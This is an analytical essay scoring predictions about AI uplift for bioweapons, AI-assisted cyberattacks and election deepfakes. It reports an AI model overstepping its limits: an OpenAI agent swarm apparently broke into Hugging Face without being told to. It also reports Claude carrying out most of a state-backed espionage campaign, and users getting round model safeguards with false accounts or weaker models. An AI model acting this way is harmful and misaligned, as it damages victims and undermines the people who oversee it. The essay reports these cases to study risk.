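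The trial doesn't quite rule out an increase of that size. At the top of the 95% range for its main result, models would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, or just over 10 percentage points. But the trial's tasks were easier than making a dangerous virus, because the laboratory was fully equipped and participants never had to combine the steps into a single project. The trial also didn't test whether AI could help plan an attack, which is the other half of Righetti's scenario.

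### Why good test scores gave novices so little help

AI passed the virology test at least five years before most experts expected, but it helped novices less than almost anyone predicted. Both can be true because experts write the test questions, and they already know what information matters. A novice may describe a problem wrongly, or be unable to carry out the advice even when it is correct.

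Much of what happened in the trial fits this explanation. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at the one task where the researchers could check this. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work, though a model might have been able to use one to identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to copy a movement after watching someone do it. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped them.

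Many readers concluded that hands-on skill was the main barrier. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the research organization RAND challenged this after reviewing the participants' chats and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. They could do this entirely on a computer, so a language model should have been good at it.

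Sixty people with models requested materials. The original study counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 finished the task, which made the practical work look very difficult. However, the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another 4 had used the wrong method. Of the other 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, a success rate of 41%.

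The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also handle badly written questions better. If the other 31 people had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 would have finished this task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that a repeat of the trial with today's models could show that they help considerably more.

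### What has changed in 2026

The models tested in the trial are now well out of date. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way, according to METR, whose account comes from one of the researchers who ran it. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Insiders who warn about next year's models can therefore always say that the laboratory evidence is about older ones, and they will usually be right. METR suggests running such trials every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for this industry, but it took four people more than a year.

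The trial also provides little evidence about OpenAI's prediction. For most of the eight weeks, the OpenAI models available were o3 and others that the company had rated below High. Participants got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. OpenAI's definition of High also refers to people with "basic relevant training", but most participants had almost none.

Studies of work done on a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, their accuracy was roughly 17%, compared with 5% for the internet-only group, so they still got most answers wrong. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. About 90%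 of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that safeguards may not stop misuse at the access stage.

People who already know some biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote considerably better plans with AI than with the internet alone, though evaluators didn't consider any fully workable. METR also wants trials with teams of experts, but these are harder to run than trials with novices, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

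The most recent trial with novices appears in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by Reflection, an American AI company. Novices used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or a Chinese model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help. This is weak evidence that a model is either harmless or dangerous, because Reflection says the sample was small and distorted by one participant's unusual result. The trial also compared two AI models with each other, which is a reasonable way to test whether releasing Beam adds to the danger but a poor way to measure how much AI itself helps. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

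No large laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published yet. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had at most ten participants, too few to settle the question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the Active Site trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory and describes the evidence overall as mixed. But it cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide someone through recreating a live virus. This supports Amodei's prediction as far as knowledge is concerned, but it doesn't show how many people could follow the guidance.

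Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts for the next trial. The median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if the experiment were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. Half of the answers for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, which looks overconfident given the mistakes that newer models no longer make. The panel's median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

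### Evidence of use

No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, but *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed the cases in September 2026. Some of the scientists used false accounts or intermediaries to get around Anthropic's restrictions. When Claude refused one group's request, they took it to another company's model with weaker safeguards, so Anthropic's precautions may only have moved the problem elsewhere.

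The cases don't show that anyone was building a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the research concerned existing threats to public health, which scientists have good reasons to study. He thought the secrecy could be a sign of a weapons program, or of researchers who wanted the best tools and lived in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In a separate 30-day search, Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and considered most of them ordinary civilian science.

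Amodei and OpenAI had mainly warned that AI would let people with little expertise make biological weapons. The people in these five cases were working scientists, some with state or military backing, who could probably have done much of the research without Claude. Anthropic can see what they asked but not what they would have achieved without its model, so the cases provide almost no evidence about how much Claude helped them.

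## Predictions about AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can check predictions about them much sooner than predictions about biological attacks. But investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so several important predictions are only partly settled.

### The British government's forecasts

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes some of the most carefully worded forecasts. Its analysts count as insiders because they read classified intelligence and its incident team helps victims of serious attacks. They use British intelligence agencies' shared probability scale, in which "unlikely" means 25–35%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

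NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. These are the main forecasts in the two assessments:

| Forecast | Stated probability | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | At least 95% | More serious incidents in Britain at first, but no clear rise in the total |
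| January 2024: attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | 25–35% | No publicly known case |
| May 2025: AI tools help a wider range of states and criminals break into networks | 80–90% | Yes, by November 2026 |
| May 2025: AI adds to attacks by improving existing methods, without creating new ones | 80–90% | Yes, so far |
| May 2025: someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | 25–35% | In simulations, with no confirmed criminal case |

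The forecast about volume and impact was the most confident, but it is hard to check because the NCSC's public figures don't show which attacks involved AI. The figures below are for years ending in August and come from HSToday, CPO Magazine and Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*:

| Year | Reports received | Incidents the NCSC handled | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
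| 2023–24 | Similar to the next year | Similar to the next year | 89 |
| 2024–25 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2025–26 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled in 2024–25, while the total number of incidents barely changed. Nationally significant incidents are those in the top three categories of the NCSC's severity scale, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. They included ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. CPO Magazine mentions the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op, in which hackers stole tens of millions of customer records. The NCSC may therefore have been right about impact. Its figures give little support to the forecast about volume, but they are a poor measure of volume because most victims never contact the NCSC.

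The fall to 80 nationally significant incidents in the following year is suspicious. In April 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that Britain was handling four of these incidents a week and that the rate had been fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, there would have been about 130 by the time he spoke, far more than the 80 later reported for the whole year. The NCSC probably changed how it classifies incidents, in which case the fall is weak evidence that attacks became less serious.

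The 2024 assessment also said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". This is a bad test of whether its predictions came true, because attacks can increase for other reasons. A criminal gang can hire more people, and a war can give a government more reasons to attack its enemies.

### Kevin Mandia's one-year prediction

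Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, a company that investigates computer break-ins, predicted in April 2025 that an attack using AI agents was a year away, according to Axios' *Mandiant founder warns of AI-powered cyberattacks* (2025). He also thought people probably wouldn't recognize it as the work of AI. They would wonder how the attackers had done it, he said, and "it's probably AI behind it".

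The event came about seven months before the predicted deadline. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 institutions, a campaign the company had detected in mid-September. According to Security Management's *A Recent Cyberattack Nearly Ran Itself*, Claude did 80–90% of the work while people mostly supervised. It scouted the targets, stole login details, moved deeper into their networks, and kept notes so that a second team could take over.

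Mandia's prediction came true at the use stage, but it required only one attack, which is much less than a tipping point. Netskope, a security company, said in a podcast that some critics thought Anthropic's report lacked key evidence. Outsiders can't easily check the 80–90% figure, since it comes from Anthropic's view of its own customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic recognized this attack as AI's work because it could see what its model was doing, so Mandia was wrong in this case to expect that nobody would. Other attacks may have gone unrecognized, as he expected, but we can't count them.

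The attack also suggests that the NCSC's 2024 assessment underestimated how much AI would help attackers move from one computer to another inside a network. Its analysts had rated how much AI would help different attackers with each part of an attack over the next two years. They expected the most help with deceiving people, especially for attackers with few skills. They expected "minimal uplift" in moving between computers, even for the most capable states. Claude reportedly did this for a state-sponsored group about four months before the forecast period ended.

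At least one insider's prediction was too late. Neil Thacker of Netskope had predicted that 2026 would probably be the first year with a data breach driven by AI agents. After Anthropic's report, he acknowledged that it had happened in 2025. As with fraud, AI can help attackers break into systems long before it is reliable.

Mandia gave his prediction for a series in *Future of Cybersecurity* in which Sabin asks prominent security figures for one prediction each about the next year. Because they each make only one, they have a reason to choose an interesting one. Mandia also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to CyberScoop, his newer company, Armadin, has built AI agents that can break into networks on their own.

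### Claude Mythos Preview and the time left to prepare

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave more than 40 technology companies access so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers got similar models. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic offered the companies $100 million in free use of the model and gave another $4 million to open-source security projects.

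The value of this head start depended on how long it would last. Anthropic wrote only that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". A figure of six to eighteen months has circulated since then. It is often attributed to Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, but the evidence that he gave it is weak. *Everything an AI Knows about another AI* (2026), an AI-written blog, attributes the figure to Anthropic and its press coverage, and credits Graham only with saying that other companies were already building models with similar abilities. If the figure is right, other laboratories should match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and October 2027.

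Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook and now works at the security company Corridor, told Platformer that open-weight models would take "something like six months" to catch up with the leading models at finding bugs. After that, he said, every ransomware criminal would be able to find bugs and use them in attacks, cheaply and without leaving traces for the police. His deadline was therefore early October 2026.

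To score these predictions, we need to know how far ahead Mythos Preview was. Two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished between finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to break in. An attacker needs both abilities to use a new flaw.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Skeptics who had argued that the two models were equally good were often looking at scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

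The gap was larger on some harder tests. In one set of tasks that require a complete attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of attempts, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro never succeeded.

The seven-month figure also gives a simple forecast to compare with the insiders' predictions. If progress had continued on the earlier trend, a leading model would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using Epoch AI's full range. Most laboratories are behind the leaders, which is a reason to expect some of them to take longer. The forecast dates overlap with much of the insiders' window of six to eighteen months. Anyone with the test scores could have made a similar prediction by extending the trend, so even if the insiders' prediction comes true, it will be weak evidence that Anthropic's private information helped.

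### Can open-weight models find bugs as well?

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. In April 2026, 21 large organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262% more. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. But Project Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

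The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and gave four mistaken reports. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

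This makes Stamos's prediction hard to score. It was about bug finding, the ability on which Mythos Preview's lead was least clear, so open-weight models may have been closer than he thought when he spoke. But recognizing a flaw in code that someone has picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines. As of June, Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that still distinguished between the best models. His wording was also ambiguous, since catching up could mean matching the leading models of April or those of October.

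The best late-2026 evidence comes from actual attacks. On November 24, seven weeks after Stamos's deadline, the NCSC reported that attackers were combining automated hacking programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The resellers sell access to commercial models without the companies' permission. Stamos was right that open-weight models would soon be useful to attackers. But the NCSC's report doesn't show that these models are as good as the leading ones, and criminals who can buy illegal access to the leading models don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

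His prediction about ransomware has much less support. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, whereas he had expected criminals to find bugs and turn them into weapons. Some may be doing so without anyone noticing. Defenders have also used the time to fix flaws. In November, Horne said that developers had patched more than a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, in one month. If Project Glasswing and similar efforts left criminals with fewer bugs to find, the warning may have helped prevent the attacks he predicted.

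### How close are fully automated attacks?

One of the NCSC's forecasts from May 2025 now looks too cautious. Its analysts thought it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 and wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". About four months later, according to Anthropic, people were doing only 10–20% of the work in a real espionage campaign.

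Then, in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute told Mythos Preview to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. Epoch AI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a network called Cooling Tower, where every other model had failed all 10. The swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face is further evidence that AI can attack a real company without a person directing each step, although nobody had told the agents to break in.

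The capability may therefore already exist, at least against some targets, but there is still no well-documented case of criminals or spies using AI to run an advanced attack from beginning to end without supervision. If we take "unlikely" as 30%, the NCSC's Brier score will be 0.49 if the event counts as having happened and 0.09 if it doesn't. The NCSC's analysts didn't specify what "advanced" means or whether a simulation counts, and the score depends on both. To their credit, they also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

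### The open letter of August 2026

By the summer of 2026, official warnings had become more urgent. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote.

In an open letter published on August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organizations predicted that "in the coming months", attacks using AI would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" as models around the world improved. They said hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure were at risk.

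The signatories used "will", so their claim is stronger than Hassabis's prediction of what "could" happen. But they gave no numbers, and "the coming months" has no clear end. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes that they also made no specific commitments to spend money or act by a certain date. Because the 100-plus organizations all endorsed the same text, their endorsements are not independent forecasts.

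The NCSC's report of November 24 is the best early test of these predictions. The agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organizations in several sectors had reported incidents. Attackers were using AI agents to run programs designed for security testers, who attack their clients' systems to find weaknesses. Attackers reportedly used one of these programs to carry out a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the same program.

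The signatories were right that attacks would become more widespread, at least in Britain. It is less clear that they became "far more" widespread, because the NCSC published no counts. A marked rise could mean 30% or 300%, and it might not mean more attacks overall. If some attackers merely switched to AI tools, the number of AI-assisted attacks on British organizations could rise from 50 to 400 a month while the total stayed at 1,000.

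There is some reason to suspect this. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks earlier, on November 3, officials had said that AI was uncovering many more software flaws but that experts hadn't yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws. That statement and the later one can both be true if existing attackers switched to AI, if attackers with AI made more attempts on old weaknesses and left the newly discovered flaws alone, or if the NCSC learned a lot in those three weeks.

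The prediction that attacks would become far more sophisticated has been less accurate. The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. Organizations could have prevented nearly all the attacks by following standard security advice. The attacks also left many signs for defenders to notice, whereas sophisticated attackers usually try to stay hidden.

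One defense of the letter is that AI makes a given attacker more effective. The NCSC credits the new programs with "an uplift in capability" because they work quickly, search exhaustively and learn from their failures. An attacker who can try far more targets is much more dangerous, even if he still gets into only the poorly secured ones. But most people would call such attacks more widespread rather than more sophisticated.

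The harm has also been limited so far. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold that they or their agents could use later. This is serious for the victims, but far short of the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that officials have long warned about. But only three months have passed since the letter, and a foothold gained in October may lead to damage in January.

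### Marks so far and the forecasts for 2028

The NCSC made another prediction on November 3, when Horne launched its annual review and warned of a "real prospect" that cyber incidents in Britain would soon increase more than ever before. This is vaguer than the agency's written assessments, because "real prospect" isn't on its scale of probabilities.

The NCSC's new forecasts for 2028 do use the scale. It considers it "highly likely" (80–90%) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then. It gives the same probability that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI in their cyber operations. People could still disagree about whether these forecasts came true. "By 2028" could mean 14 or 26 months from the date of the forecast. A single case would fulfil the malware forecast, but someone would have to prove that AI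 powered the malware.

| Prediction | Deadline | Stage | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandia, April 2025: an attack using AI agents | April 2026 | Use | Hit |
| Anthropic, as reported in April 2026: other laboratories match Mythos Preview | October 2026 to October 2027 | Capability | Not yet due |
| Stamos, April 2026: open-weight models catch up in finding bugs | October 2026 | Access | Unsettled |
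| Stamos, April 2026: every ransomware criminal can then find and weaponize bugs | October 2026 | Access | No public evidence |
| Open letter, August 2026: attacks far more widespread | "The coming months" | Use | Right direction, size unknown |
| Open letter, August 2026: attacks far more sophisticated | "The coming months" | Use | Little sign of it so far |
| NCSC, November 2026: AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on infrastructure | 2028 | Use | Not yet due |

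Insiders were most accurate when they predicted that something would happen at least once or would increase, and less accurate when they predicted a change in the kind of attack. The only prediction that clearly came true was also the easiest to satisfy, so this record doesn't show that insiders can tell when a tipping point is coming.

The NCSC has become more alarmed about AI's cyber capability since its November report. In December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title describes what models can do, which supports the signatories' reason for expecting worse attacks but doesn't yet show that attackers have carried them out.

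### Why it is hard to count AI-enabled attacks

A stolen password looks the same whether a person or an AI agent stole it. Investigators can sometimes infer AI involvement from an attack's speed or the style of its code, but people write fast scripts too. In the espionage case, Anthropic could read the attackers' conversations with its model. But as attackers move to open-weight models, AI companies may see a smaller share of the misuse even while the total grows.

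Today's attacks are easier to count because they are noisy. The NCSC warns that future programs may be designed for stealth, in which case the number of known AI-assisted attacks could fall while the real number rises. The known number could also rise faster than the real one, because once the NCSC and the FBI have told companies what to look for, they will find AI in attacks they would previously have attributed to a person.

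Many of the figures come from companies that sell security products. Darktrace (2026), which sells AI-based security, reports that 87% of security professionals are seeing more AI-driven threats. The survey measures what respondents believe they are seeing, which may be influenced by the warnings they read. Such beliefs can also change considerably within a year. The share of respondents who said their organizations weren't adequately prepared for AI-driven attacks fell from 60% in 2024 to 45% a year later, even though AI had improved greatly in the meantime.

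Google Cloud, which sells security services, predicts that AI will enable mass exploitation campaigns. It says it has already seen attackers use language models to develop exploits. Google probably sees more attacks than almost anyone, so its account is useful evidence that this happens. But Google gives no count, so outsiders can't tell whether it is common.

The NCSC doesn't sell anything, which makes its November report more convincing, although government agencies also compete for money. The annual review that warned of an unprecedented rise also announced £130 million for two programs, one to use AI to find weaknesses and the other to build a national network of defensive AI agents. The November report is also more credible because it includes details that make the threat sound less impressive, such as how easy the attacks are to detect.

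Predicting something that has already begun is also easy. When the open letter came out, a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure was already under way, including one on American water systems in which the attackers had apparently used a script written by AI. The NCSC dates the rise in Britain from September, within days of the letter. The signatories included cloud and security companies that would have been among the first to notice an increase, so they may have been describing what they were already seeing. Such a warning is still valuable to a hospital that can't see the increase itself, but it shows less foresight than predicting the rise a year earlier would have.

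The NCSC's next annual review should provide a better test, because it will cover the 12 months from September 2026, starting five days after the letter. The number of reports rose by 6% in the last review, from 1,727 to 1,831. Another 6% rise would bring it to about 1,940, which someone could predict from the existing trend without insider knowledge. A doubling to more than 3,600 would be strong evidence that attacks had become far more widespread, provided that the NCSC hadn't changed its counting rules again. To show that AI was responsible, the agency would also have to publish how many of the attacks involved AI and how its investigators could tell.

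## Predictions about deepfakes, elections and fraud

In September 2019, Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who makes deepfakes, gave two different forecasts within three days. On Wednesday, he told a conference at MIT that easy-to-use tools for making "perfect" deepfakes, undetectable to the naked eye, were two to three years away. On Friday, he told CNBC that ordinary people would be able to make "perfectly real" ones in six to twelve months, according to Futurism's *Deepfake Pioneer*.

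The second forecast, about access, had a deadline between March and September 2020. It is easier to check than most predictions about cyberattacks because anyone can look at a deepfake and judge how convincing it is.

When CNBC asked what had changed, Li said he had to "recalibrate" because of the growing attention to deepfakes and the popularity of Zao, a Chinese app that puts a user's face into scenes from films. But Zao launched on August 30 and topped China's iPhone download chart that weekend, according to WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected*, so it was already popular when Li gave the longer estimate. Zao's task was also fairly easy, because its makers chose the scenes. The fake Vladimir Putin video that Li showed at the conference was clearly manipulated, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfectly real’ deepfake videos likely publicly accessible within six months*.

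In 2020, people could make amusing face swaps on their phones, but a convincing fake still took skill and time. In early 2021, the visual effects artist Chris Umé fooled many viewers with videos of a fake Tom Cruise. He worked with a professional impersonator and spent weeks on each clip.

Li's forecast came close to true in 2025. That December, Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (Lyu, 2025) that deepfakes could now reliably fool non-experts in many everyday situations, especially on low-resolution video calls and social media. He added that consumer tools had pushed the technical barrier "almost to zero". If we date the event to his article, it came five years and three months after Li's final deadline and more than three years after the end of the range Li had given on the Wednesday. Li's first forecast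 was therefore wrong too, but by much less.

Li told WBUR that even "the best possible algorithm" would be unable to recognize a perfect deepfake. This stricter version of the prediction may not have come true, since Lyu still recommends forensic software. Ordinary people are more likely to ask a chatbot, which may not help. When the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even content they had made themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

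The number of deepfakes has clearly risen, but the published figures are unreliable. Lyu cites an estimate by the security company DeepStrike that there were about 500,000 deepfakes online in 2023 and 8 million in 2025, "with annual growth nearing 900%". But a 16-fold rise in two years is an average fourfold rise each year, which is annual growth of 300%, not 900%.

### The staged release of GPT-2

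In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing emails (which trick people into giving away passwords). The company released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, so that researchers could look for misuse between releases.

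By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but nobody had found extremists doing it. People in a survey also rated text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the version released in August, with average scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10.

OpenAI gave no date for the misuse it feared, so its warning can't be checked against a deadline. Nine quiet months were also weak evidence about the future, because GPT-2's text often drifted off topic and a human writer would have been more useful to a propagandist. Later models removed that obstacle. In 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a far more powerful model, and news outlets again predicted a surge in misinformation. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Sayash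 Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, reports no evidence that anyone had used LLaMA or similar models to persuade voters on a large scale.

Propagandists did eventually use language models in the way OpenAI had feared. In October 2026, according to Ahmed, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. OpenAI had caught other influence operations using its models by 2024, but this one is relevant to an argument Kapoor and Narayanan have made since 2023. They think the hard part of spreading misinformation is getting people to see it, and that AI doesn't make this easier. In this case, AI seems to have helped with that too, because the articles were good enough for real editors to publish. Their publication doesn't show how many people read or believed them.

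### Warnings before the 2024 elections

About two billion people were expected to vote in 2024, and many insiders and officials thought AI would mislead them. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he was worried about models that could persuade voters in one-on-one conversations, with an election coming the next year. That August, he wrote that personalized persuasion combined with realistic fake media would be a powerful force. Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences, according to Tech Policy Press.

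Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on detecting deepfakes, made a more careful prediction, but it is no easier to score. In an August 2024 debate, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), he wrote that such misinformation would "definitely impact" the election, though nobody knew how much. By a loose standard, it already had, because in January up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters had received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary.

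The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was one of three groups that later looked for the predicted damage. It searched for individual cases. In a report before the British election of July 2024, it found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. Its researchers then followed the British, French and European Parliament campaigns through June and July. They confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in Britain, according to IET (2024), published by a British engineering institution. They found far more in the US presidential campaign, but still a "relatively moderate" amount, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

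In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* (January 2025), Stockwell told a parliamentary committee that the institute had "no conclusive evidence" that AI had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. He thought this was mainly because politicians and influencers produced much more of the misleading material than AI did, and because people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

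Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a database kept by the magazine *WIRED*. They judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as a video slowed down to make Kamala Harris seem to slur her words, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

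This is good evidence that AI added little to the fakes that people noticed in 2024. It is weaker evidence about what Altman feared, because a few hundred dollars is cheap for one video but very expensive for one conversation. At $200 each, 100,000 personalized fakes would cost $20 million to make by hand, whereas AI could make them for very little. A private chat with a voter is also unlikely to end up in a journalist's database. Kapoor and Narayanan were also partly evaluating their own forecast, since they had predicted in 2023 that there would be no flood of AI misinformation.

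Meta could see much more than either group. Clegg (2024) reports in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms around major elections in places including the US, India, Brazil and the EU. He also reports that AI had made covert influence networks only slightly more productive. Clegg ran Meta's global affairs, so he had a reason to present its platforms as safe. The 1% figure also leaves out anything fact-checkers didn't notice, and it wouldn't include the Russian-linked videos about the US election that Clegg says appeared on X and Telegram instead.

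The warnings may have helped to keep that percentage low. In February 2024, Meta and dozens of other companies pledged to fight deceptive AI content in that year's elections. In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the candidates and President Biden. Many of those requests were probably jokes, and determined users could have switched to another tool, so we can't count each refusal as a deepfake prevented.

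### The elections of 2025 and 2026

More than 100 national elections took place in 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes AI-enabled financial scams, attempts to lower turnout, and disinformation that had become harder to debunk. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she went on to win easily.

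Spending on AI-generated political ads then rose sharply in the United States. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 such ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 for the 2024 campaign, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Earlier in October, Franz and Ridout (2026) had put the 2026 total at $80 million in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*.

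The $137 million is the value of the ads as advertising, not the amount campaigns spent on AI. Some of the rise may also reflect better detection, though the project says its count is almost certainly too low. Even so, a rise of more than 2,700-fold is a tipping point in use by any reasonable definition. It came two years after the election that most of the warnings were about. Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80% of the ads, according to the *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), whereas the warnings had been about foreign agents and anonymous tricksters.

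Not all of these ads are misuse. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton under the slogan "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater", which many viewers would have taken as a cartoon. Another, much closer to what people feared, showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

The harm is less clear. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, mentions that Republicans lost heavily and that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Texas Senate race. These results can't establish whether the deepfakes affected votes, because Talarico might have won by more without them, and a party can lose for many reasons unrelated to its ads.

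### Harm that the studies could have missed

"No evidence that AI changed a result" is a weak finding, because small effects on votes are very hard to detect. A deepfake that lowered a candidate's vote share by half a percentage point would be enough to decide a close election, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about 3 points, would be too imprecise to detect the shift. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need to compare about 157,000 voters who had seen the fake with as many similar voters who hadn't.

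This protects modest predictions such as Farid's, but not Jourová's. An atomic bomb should be visible without 314,000 volunteers.

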